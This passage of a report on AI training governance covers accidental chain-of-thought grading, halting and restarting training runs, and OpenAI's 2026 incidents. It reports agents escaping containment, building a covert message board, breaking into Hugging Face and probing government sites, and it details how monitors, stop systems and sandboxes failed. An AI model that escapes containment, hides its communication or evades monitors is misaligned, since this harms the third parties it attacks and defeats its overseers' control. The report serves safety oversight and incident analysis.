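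OpenAI's stated practice is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during RL. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had broken this practice by mistake. In the announcement, which its president, Greg Brockman (2026), shared on 8 May, OpenAI acknowledged "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading which affected released models". The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini versions, according to the news summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*.

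The fullest independent account is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, saw OpenAI's analysis before publication. In some RL training, the AI graders that helped set the reward could see the model's reasoning. OpenAI discovered this after people were already using the models, when it built software to detect the fault and ran it on past training. These graders had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks.

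OpenAI gave two reasons why the models' reasoning was, in its view, still worth monitoring. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that could not, and a measure of how informative the reasoning was to monitors stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. The company repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

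Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of its extra concern about deploying these models. Its remaining concern was about rare events. Suppose the model's reasoning revealed a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in a million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect this, but frontier RL is so extensive that even this might teach the model to stop revealing such goals in its reasoning. Redwood thought this was plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%. If it happened, the developer would lose its best evidence that something was wrong, and later models trained on this one's output could inherit the problem.

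Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward calculation and went unnoticed through three models. An earlier error affected one of the same models near the end of its training. Two leading developers have now missed this kind of fault in several models, so a written policy against it is not enough.

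OpenAI (2026) promised faster detection, better safeguards, stress tests and stronger internal checks before deployment. Before the run, an evaluator can also place a random word in a sample of reasoning and search for it in everything the graders receive. If the word appears, the run is not ready to start. The search should continue during training, because engineers change graders and tasks.

Developers also need to check the reward for ordinary flaws. In one OpenAI experiment, a model in training found two ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and each worked in nearly all of its training environments. OpenAI reports that a monitor reading the model's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging such behaviour. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a review of training data for reward hacking and lying, and such a review should be a separate completion criterion.

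### What to ask before signing

Outside testers are useful only if they have enough access. METR tested GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, which helps readers judge its independence, but OpenAI could still have blocked or delayed an unwelcome finding. Redwood at first struggled to assess key claims about the grading error because OpenAI's draft omitted crucial facts. OpenAI added most of them when Redwood objected, but kept the scale of its RL training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI reported facts selectively.

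Before testing begins, outside testers therefore need written agreement that they will have the final checkpoint, a version without refusal training, the model's full reasoning, a budget large enough for scores to level off, and the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. The developer can still remove dangerous details. To check claims about the training process, the testers also need the grader records and the amount of training affected, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

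The approver can ask the evaluators the following questions, and should treat any unanswered question as a criterion the model has not yet met.

| Question | Evidence to see before signing |
|---|---|
| Which file did you test? | A hash that matches the checkpoint put forward, and the date of each test |
| Could the model have seen the questions? | Its score on questions written after the team collected the training data |
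| Would more effort reveal a dangerous ability? | Scores at several budgets, with the attacker's assumed money, skill and time |
| Did refusals hide anything? | Results from a version without refusal training |
| How often is the grader wrong? | A human review of randomly chosen passes and failures |
| How did the model get its answers? | Full records of a random sample, including any forbidden shortcuts |
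| Can the model tell these tests from real work? | A measured rate for each behaviour test, and findings from monitored real use |
| What determined the reward? | A record of what every grader could see at each stage, and a search for reward hacking |
| Which results did you correct, repeat or discard? | A complete list with reasons, including changes that lowered the score |
| What could outside testers not see, do or publish? | A statement that comes directly from them |

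## Halting a run and restarting it

Most halts have causes unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as a chip failure or a jump in the loss, and last until software or an engineer restarts the run. Teams have years of practice with these halts, but some of the habits they have formed are dangerous when they halt a run because of something the model did.

### Machine failures

Every update normally combines results from all the chips in a run, so one failed chip usually stops the whole job. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it running.

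After a failure, the software reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but saving them takes time. If training pauses for s minutes at each save, failures come every M minutes on average, and the team saves every T minutes, the share of time lost is roughly s/T + T/(2M). This share is lowest when T = √(2sM). With one-minute saves and a failure every eight hours, the best interval is 31 minutes, which loses about 6% of the time. Saving every three hours would lose 19%.

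Replacing a machine adds further delay. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, on 384 chips. Each machine held its own copy of the 24-terabyte dataset, and a replacement took an hour and a half to copy it. The team therefore kept a spare machine with the data already loaded and ran tests on it until it was needed.

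Some newer software can recover from lost machines without checkpoints. Several groups of machines each hold the whole model, so the others can continue while one recovers. PyTorch, the project that develops a widely used training library, kept a test job running through 1,200 failures this way. Teams still need checkpoints in case the training itself goes wrong, because a bad update reaches every group.

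No one needs to approve a relaunch after a machine failure, as long as the software restores the same weights, optimizer state and position in the data, and logs the halt.

### Jumps in the loss

A sudden jump in the loss may correct itself within a few steps. If the loss stays high, reloading the latest checkpoint may not help, because the model then gets the same data in the same order and the loss can jump again.

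The best-known remedy for jumps in the loss comes from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports about 20 jumps during training. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches (a batch is the set of examples used for one update). The loss did not jump again at the same point. To test whether bad data was the cause, the team also trained on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint. The loss did not jump, so the problem arose only when particular data was combined with a particular state of the weights.

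This may explain why the K2 Team, whose run kept failing at the same point, got past it only by rolling back another 500 steps. Hugging Face admits that it does not fully understand these instabilities, so engineers often restart a run without knowing why the fix worked.

Sometimes the order of the data causes the problem. SmolLM3's loss became noisier after the team changed the software that feeds data to the model, because the new version read each document straight through and one long, low-quality file could fill a batch. The team reshuffled the data, which took about an hour, instead of rewriting the software, because its reserved time on the machines was running out.

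A team that skips data should record which batches it skipped. Otherwise its list of what the model has trained on will be wrong, and contamination checks depend on that list. The team should also limit automatic rollbacks, perhaps to two at the same point in the run, after which the software should call an engineer.

### Patching, rolling back or starting again

Some bugs harm a model without causing a jump in the loss. About two days and a trillion tokens into the SmolLM3 run, the loss was falling and test scores were rising. But the scores were lower than those of the team's previous model, SmolLM2, at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 was smaller, with 1.7 billion weights. The team noticed because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints.

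The team had already tested the other changes, so it mainly suspected the software that split SmolLM3 between two chips, which was needed because the model was too large for one. It trained a smaller model both split and whole, and the split version did worse. Both chips had used the same random seed to set the initial weights, so the two halves of the model started out correlated. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. Before relaunching, it checked that split and whole models now performed alike, and it compared two more test runs, at the full 3 billion weights, with SmolLM2.

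Rolling back would not have helped, because the fault was in the initial weights and therefore in every checkpoint. Restarting meant that about two days of training on 384 chips were lost, or roughly 18,000 GPU-hours and 9% of the planned tokens. If the run had continued, Hugging Face expected a model about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the training compute. Restarting was clearly right after one trillion tokens, but it would have been much harder to justify after eight trillion.

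The choice depends largely on when the fault entered:

| Fault | Latest clean checkpoint | Usual response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed machine | The last one saved | Relaunch | Minutes of repeated work |
| Loss that jumps and stays high | Shortly before the jump | Roll back and skip data | Hundreds of steps |
| Slow data loading | The last one saved | Patch | Engineers' time |
| Corrupted data source | Before the team added the source | Patch or roll back | Days or weeks |
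| Wrong initial weights | None | Start again | All the training so far |

A short experiment can settle whether to roll back or patch the run with the corrupted source. Suppose the source entered on day 45 of a 100-day run and engineers discover it on day 60. Rolling back sets the run back 15 days. To estimate the delay from patching, they train a copy from day 45 for three days without the source. If the copy takes 2.2 days to reach the loss that the original run had on day 48, the bad data wasted 0.8 days in every three, or about four days in all. Patching therefore sets the run back about seven days, including the three spent on the experiment. If the team decides to roll back, the experiment has already completed the first three days of retraining.

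This calculation counts only lost progress. If the source contained test questions or private medical records, a patched model may still retain them, which could justify rolling back even if it takes another eight days. Patches also accumulate, and Hugging Face warns that too many shortcuts make a system hard to maintain. An approver would also find it hard to tell how the model was produced.

### Who stops a run over safety, and how fast

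After a halt over the model's behaviour, reloading the last checkpoint could bring back the same model that caused the trouble. A model with access to tools can also do harm while people discuss whether to stop it. Each level of authority therefore needs its own triggers and a deadline, as in this example:

| Who or what must stop the run | When | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The model reaches the internet, nobody acknowledges a top-priority alert, or the control system fails | Seconds after detection or a missed deadline |
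| On-call staff | They cannot show that a top-priority alert is false | 30 minutes |
| Run owner | A test score meets a halt trigger, or the model does something nobody can explain | The same day |
| Senior approver | A key claim in the safety case proves false, or one fault affects several runs | One day |

The table lists who has a duty to act. Anyone on duty should still be able to stop the run earlier without permission.

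OpenAI's published rules cover the first two rows. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check how it used its tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. A top-priority alert then starts the 30-minute limit, described earlier, for showing that the alert is false. Model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order.

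A halt that met all these targets could still come an hour after the first sign of trouble, with the last 35 seconds accounting for about 1% of the delay. OpenAI therefore automates the decision in some cases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that the monitor can raise an alert or pause a job itself, depending on the risk.

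卜 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline. This helps if the engineer on call is asleep, but not if someone acknowledges the alert and then takes too long to decide. In September 2026, for example, a person began checking an alert within 18 minutes of the event, yet the job ran for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the stop mechanism had failed. It would also help to pause a run after 30 minutes unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false, and to have a second way to cut off the job.

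OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA*, links it to an alert that did not lead to the expected halt. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The 35-second delay occurs because this software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

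The system works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room crashes or somebody tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no model output until it recovers. This design is safer, but one fault can stop every job at once, and engineers may be tempted to build a way around it. A team should therefore rehearse halts on live runs and measure the time from the halt order to the last token and the last update.

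The ten-person company with the eye-scan model needs much less, because its model only labels images. A command that ends the job and a list of people to phone are enough.

### What a halt has to cover

A halt order should list what must stop. Control Room cuts off model output, which soon starves an RL run because the updates depend on the model's latest attempts. Pretraining uses existing text and needs no output from the model, so it needs its own stop command. A full safety halt has five parts:

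| Part | What to stop or lock |
|---|---|
| Updates | The run itself and any branches from affected checkpoints |
| Testing | All tests, except those the investigators need |
| Staff use | Open sessions, scheduled tasks and agents working in the background |
| Copies | Checkpoints, merged or lower-precision versions, and files that outside testers hold |
| Data already produced | Answers used to train other models, grades used as rewards, and code in use |

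If a halt stops only the weight updates, the model keeps all the capabilities it had. Tests may give it the same tools it had in training, and staff may give it additional ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company paused all frontier-model output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access.

A model's output can spread a fault after its training run is halted. Suppose a fault entered at step 40,000 and staff halted the run at step 52,000. Before the halt, another team fine-tuned a copy from step 44,000, and a third team used the step-50,000 checkpoint to grade answers in its own RL run. The halt should cover the fine-tuned copy and every checkpoint of the third team's run since it first used those grades. A search for copies of the weights would not find the third team's run. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines call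 for a training process that makes such uses easy to identify, so that staff can remove the effects of a misaligned model's output.

Investigators also need to look for anything the model left outside the run, such as files, accounts or scheduled programs. OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board, and a restarted model could read any such messages that survived the halt.

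Halting everything can hinder the investigation, because finding the cause usually means running the model again. Named investigators should be able to run it in a sealed environment without network access. They also need the evidence intact, so the team should lock the affected checkpoints but not delete them. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

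Most engineering halts need only the first part. If a power supply fails, staff can continue using last week's approved checkpoint.

### Conditions for a restart

The following conditions apply to restarting a run after a safety halt. The last column lists evidence that a team in a hurry might accept but that should not be enough to justify a restart.

| Condition | What the approvers need to see | What is not enough |
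|---|---|---|
| Somebody has established the cause | The behaviour appears when the suspected cause is present and stops when investigators remove it | A plausible explanation |
| The evaluator has tested the fix | Replays of the original incident, plus variations the engineers have not seen | No recurrence while the run was stopped |
| The team has identified the affected checkpoints | A list by hash, including branches and models trained on the output | The name of the run |
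| The restart checkpoint meets the criteria | New results for every safety test and halt trigger that applies at this stage | Results from before the halt |
| Someone other than the run owner approves | Signatures from the approvers named before the run | The run owner's assurance |

SmolLM3's engineers came close to meeting the first condition by training the same model with and without the suspected fault. OpenAI's guidelines call for similar experiments on misaligned behaviour: ablations, which repeat part of the training without one ingredient, and resampling, which runs the model many times from the same point to see how often the behaviour returns. The company also wants regular internal updates during an investigation, and a way for employees to request the raw records and samples of the model's output.

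Replaying past incidents is a good way to start testing a fix. Before letting staff use the long-horizon model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It also turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

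A small set of replays cannot rule out a behaviour that recurs only occasionally. If the behaviour does not return in 20 independent replays, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 replays with no recurrence.

Sometimes nobody can find the cause. Engineers will restart a run after an unexplained jump in the loss, because another jump mostly wastes time. After a safety halt, the approvers should allow a restart without a known cause only as a written exception. They would need to see that the restart checkpoint predates the behaviour that prompted the halt and that containment would hold if the behaviour returned. An unexplained escape from containment could not meet that standard, because nobody could show that containment would hold.

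For the first weeks after a restart, the team should monitor the model more closely and give it fewer permissions. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI redeployed the long-horizon model only on a restricted basis. If a halt covers many jobs, the team should restart them separately, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments, which makes sense because that work can help show whether the rest is safe to resume.

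### False alarms and what they cost

At an invented price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 10,000 chips idle costs $10,000 for a half-hour pause and $480,000 for a day-long halt, which is a reason to treat pauses and halts differently. The job can stay paused while staff check an alert, and the approvers can agree in advance that it may resume if on-call staff prove the alert false and one person from outside the run confirms this. If the staff can't prove the alert false within the deadline, the pause becomes a halt and all the restart conditions apply.

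Monitoring may use more computing than false alarms waste. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as generating the output being monitored, though the figure varies widely. If generating output takes 60% of the computing in a 16-week RL run, monitoring adds 12%, or about 13 days' worth of computing. The one-person rule described earlier would cause about one and a half false halts over the same period, or a day and a half of lost time if each lasts a day. Making people slower to stop a run would therefore save little time.

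Frequent false alerts do more harm because they teach staff to ignore alerts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags ten sessions a day and there is one real danger a month. Staff would see about 300 false alerts for each real one. If a second automated check dismissed 95% of the false alerts, about 15 would remain. OpenAI's investigators filter alerts this way, but a filter could also dismiss real alerts, so the evaluator should regularly plant known dangerous cases to measure how many it dismisses.

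OpenAI's monitor for staff use can pause a single session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm is false. This causes very little disruption, but the user wants the task finished and may be too quick to approve continuing. The method suits minor alerts but should never be used for top-priority ones.

When a halt proves to be a mistake, people will want to loosen the trigger immediately. They should treat that change like any other amendment to the criteria, with the same limits on who may propose it after seeing the results.

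### When to abandon a run

During a long halt, the team eventually has to decide whether to repair the run or start another. Suppose a run has made 60 days of progress and has 40 to go, and a repair would take 25 days with a 50% chance of success. The model would be finished in 65 days if the repair works, and in 125 if it fails and the team has to start again. The average is 95 days, slightly less than the 100 days it would take to start again immediately.

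A repair saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than R/S, where R is the length of the repair and S is the amount of training time it would preserve. For a 25-day repair that would preserve 60 days of progress, the break-even chance is 25/60, or 42%. If an attempt fails, the team should estimate the chance again, and it will usually be lower. For an eye-scan model that trains in an afternoon, S is so small that restarting is nearly always better.

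The formula assumes that the team can tell whether the repair has worked. If a safety fault is hidden, the team may wrongly believe it has been fixed, and the consequences could be much worse than lost time. The approvers should therefore end the run, regardless of the formula's result, if no clean checkpoint exists and nobody can show that the fault is gone, or if the behaviour returns after a fix that had passed its tests. They should also end it if the model needs safeguards that the developer does not have and cannot build by a stated date. Setting that date when the halt begins prevents a temporary halt from continuing until people forget the reason for it.

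The weights remain after a team abandons a run. Investigators may need one copy, which should have the same protection as a working model of equal ability. The team should destroy the other copies. It should also record that no one may use the abandoned checkpoints to start, grade or generate data for another run, and name the person who will delete the last copy.

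## OpenAI's halts and restarts in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped and restarted work on its most capable models several times. The company has published a good deal about what its agents did but much less about how it decided to stop or resume.

Few written criteria applied when the trouble began. OpenAI had an incident response plan, and its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for a model with Critical abilities, but no published rule specified when misbehaviour in a test should end the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

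| Date | Decision | Who decided | Condition written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let a suspicious evaluation continue | On-call staff advised it | None published |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity evaluations after a crash | Not public | None published |
| 19–25 July | Stop the evaluation, then all work on the model mainly responsible | Not public; response teams reported to executives | None published |
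| 7 August | Pause Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Not public | Yes, but it did not specify the safeguards |
| By 18 August | Pause some RL for two weeks and hold the largest planned run | Not public | None published for a pause this broad |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Not public | General aims, with no measurable standard |
| 20 September | Pause training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Not public | A duty to pause a single activity after a severe alert |
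| 1 October | Resume | Not public | General conditions, announced during the pause |

### The warning on 27 June

In June OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to one evaluation, whose agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

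OpenAI's account gives no reason for this advice. The evaluation asked agents to attack software, so the responders may have mistaken the activity for part of the task. They broke no published rule, but they already knew that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel, and stopping one evaluation would have caused little disruption. OpenAI began shutting it down permanently on 19 July, 22 days later.

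OpenAI later found warning signs in a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and test the limits of tools had become more frequent as the run went on, and training had reinforced this behaviour. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the trend was not well hidden. A halt trigger based on the rate of such attempts might have stopped the run before the model reached the evaluation.

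The evaluation also needed a better stopping rule. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the break-in. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. A limit on effort for tasks that no model had solved would have been easy to write in advance.

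### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software store. Responders found the next day that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and restricted what agents could request. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The evidence for restarting was that engineers had closed a known route. The responders of 27 June had identified the message board, but the leaders handling the crash did not know about it, so they treated the crash as a software fault. Restarting after two days was reasonable for a software fault but premature by the previous section's standard for a safety halt, because nobody had established why the agents behaved as they did or tested the repair against agents looking for another way out.

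On 8 July agents found another way to reach the internet, and they rebuilt the message board the same day.

### The break-in and the shutdown

Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently looking for answers to their test. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took internal credentials and copied private code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into systems belonging to users of two other services.

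On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

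The shutdown took longer. Staff blocked the evaluation entirely on 20 July. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down, and they had locked the weights. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, but four days later staff found another checkpoint from the family still in use and shut that down too. A complete list of checkpoints and their uses would have made that checkpoint easier to find.

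OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Its monitors for reading models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, but even a weaker monitor would have had 11 days of activity to detect.

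Outsiders have examined only part of this sequence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore excluded the advice of 27 June, the response to the crash, and the shutdown, so the public account of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

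### Astra and the August pause

OpenAI acted much faster on its next warning. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

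This is the clearest case in the sequence of a company applying a condition it had written earlier. OpenAI interpreted the condition cautiously, acting on a possibility it had not confirmed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

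On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring. It was also delaying its largest planned RL run until smaller runs and tests had produced more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause or say who had ordered it.

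These measures went beyond the written rules, which covered dangerous abilities but not whether a model behaves as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The lack of a written standard for ending the pause matters more than the lack of a written trigger for it, because anyone should be free to stop a run for a reason that no rule anticipated.

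OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra monitoring but has not disclosed what share of its total computing is monitored. Without that share or the length of the delays, outsiders can't estimate how much the slowdown cost the company.

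The delay mostly affected later models. Altman still expected to ship new models soon. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that GPT-6 Astra had already launched, so the release came within five weeks of the finding. Demand for computing was so high that OpenAI had closed new sign-ups for its $200 subscription.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Two days earlier, it had described the run as still on hold, pending more evidence of alignment. OpenAI may have obtained that evidence in those two days, or it may already have been close to a decision, but it has not published the results that justified the restart or the score they had to reach.

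### The charge that safeguards were improvised

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. The group notes that the Preparedness Framework left the details for Critical models to an update due before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not published the update when it made the Astra finding, or when it restarted the largest run three weeks later.

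The group is right about the order of events, and OpenAI partly conceded this when it announced that it would revise the framework. Isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for weights are still sensible responses to a model that can hack, and engineers could not have specified every detail in 2025. But a company that writes its standard during a costly delay can choose one it is about to meet. OpenAI could have guarded against this by publishing the standard, or giving it to an outside body, before testing whether the new systems met it.

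Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes two outside views on the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed it and argued that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom considered the effort legitimate but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also suggested that without a pause, more researchers would have left OpenAI. It is still unclear whether the RL pause ended after two weeks because the systems had met a standard or because the allotted time had run out.

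Other critics doubt that safeguards around a model are enough. In July, OpenAI had described a separate pause in staff use of the long-horizon model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the pause and the disclosure, but objected that a model willing to bypass restrictions to finish a task is still misaligned, even if other software catches it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* likewise warns against mistaking relief of the symptoms for a fix to the underlying problem.

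After the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in the same evaluation. This result is relevant to a decision on release, because customers get the model with those protections. It is much weaker support for restarting training, where the model may run without them and each update can change its tendencies.

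### The second pause

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network controls around its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. It is unclear whether this model came from the run that restarted in August. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than earlier ones.

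The incident tested the safeguards OpenAI had been building since July. Monitoring had improved greatly, with an alert within 15 minutes instead of 11 days. Containment was still inadequate, because one gap was enough to give limited internet access. The network controls OpenAI described in August were designed so that one compromised part would not by itself let a model reach the internet. The response failed too, because the stop mechanism was broken, as described in the previous section. If the alert had the highest priority, staff missed their 30-minute deadline by about two hours.

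OpenAI then halted much more than the affected run, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI says the pause began on 20 September, but it announced the pause on 25 September, the same day it disclosed that agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites.

This time OpenAI stated its conditions for resuming in advance. TechSpot reports that the company had to validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a promise to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Naming the required work was an improvement on August, but confidence is not a measurable threshold, and OpenAI did not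 say who had to be confident.

OpenAI also abandoned the affected run. According to 北京商报, the training reward already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company could not fix the problem by adding a penalty and continuing. It planned a new run with further alignment measures. Starting over meant losing the progress already made, but it avoided relying on a patch to a model that had learned to look for ways to escape.

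Work resumed on 1 October under a different approach to containment. In July, engineers had blocked particular routes to the internet. OpenAI now trained its frontier models in what it called "an offline world", with no live internet access, and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. According to the headings of OpenAI's account, those models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings suggest that the search was serious, and they show that the environment had weaknesses beyond the one that caused the pause and that a more capable model might find others.

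Three days before it resumed runs on 1 October, OpenAI published its guidelines calling for a safety case before any frontier RL run continues. It is unclear whether the resumed runs had one, or whether the board's safety committee reviewed the decision. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so outsiders could not question the evidence before training resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that staff use of OpenAI's most advanced systems had also resumed.

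OpenAI has told the public to expect more pauses. That forecast is reasonable, so it is a good idea to decide, before the next pause begins, what condition must be met to restart.

### Why Anthropic did not pause

Axios reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its RL pause, Anthropic took the position that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

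Its evidence was the August risk report discussed earlier, which argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that protections would probably contain milder forms. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk, which gives the conclusion some outside support, but only on automated research. The decision was also consistent with Anthropic's policy, which since February had promised to delay only in two narrow situations.

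The weak point is the condition that Anthropic follow its safeguards, since the same report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one safeguard's coverage. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's had internet access by mistake. The Anthropic incidents are therefore weaker evidence that its models can escape, but they are still evidence that the models may attack real systems when a barrier is missing and that people sometimes leave one out.

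北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such incidents, and that two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The rate is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but we can infer little from it about the models' restraint without knowing how many runs had an open connection. If only 30 did, for example, the models misused the connection in one in ten of those runs.

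The same newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some RL environments and paused non-essential training. If this is accurate, the two companies differed less than their public statements suggested, because both stopped some work while continuing to develop models. Anthropic's August judgement also covered only the models it had then. By November it had decided to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

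## What laws and proposed agreements between companies require

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop work and when to resume. Laws in the EU, California and New York cover both companies, but none expressly lets an authority stop a training run. These laws mainly regulate the release of models. They also affect training, because they require companies to have certain documents ready and to keep the promises they publish.

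### Europe's testing rule for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 9, a company that provides a high-risk system must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may go wrong, like the 90% sensitivity required of the mammogram model. The company can test the system at any time during development, but must have done so before selling it.

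The Act requires thresholds to be set before the test, but not before training. A company could train a model, look at its validation results, choose a threshold it expects to pass, run the final test, and arguably still comply. Article 17 narrows this gap a little by requiring written procedures for testing before, during and after development, but it doesn't require thresholds to be set before training starts. A team that wants real protection against moving its own threshold has to do more than the Act requires.

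For most uses the Act lists, such as hiring, the company checks its own compliance. A medical device like the mammogram model usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to certify products. National authorities can demand documents and require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. They can't use Article 9 to halt training, because the Act excludes research and development done before a system goes on the market.

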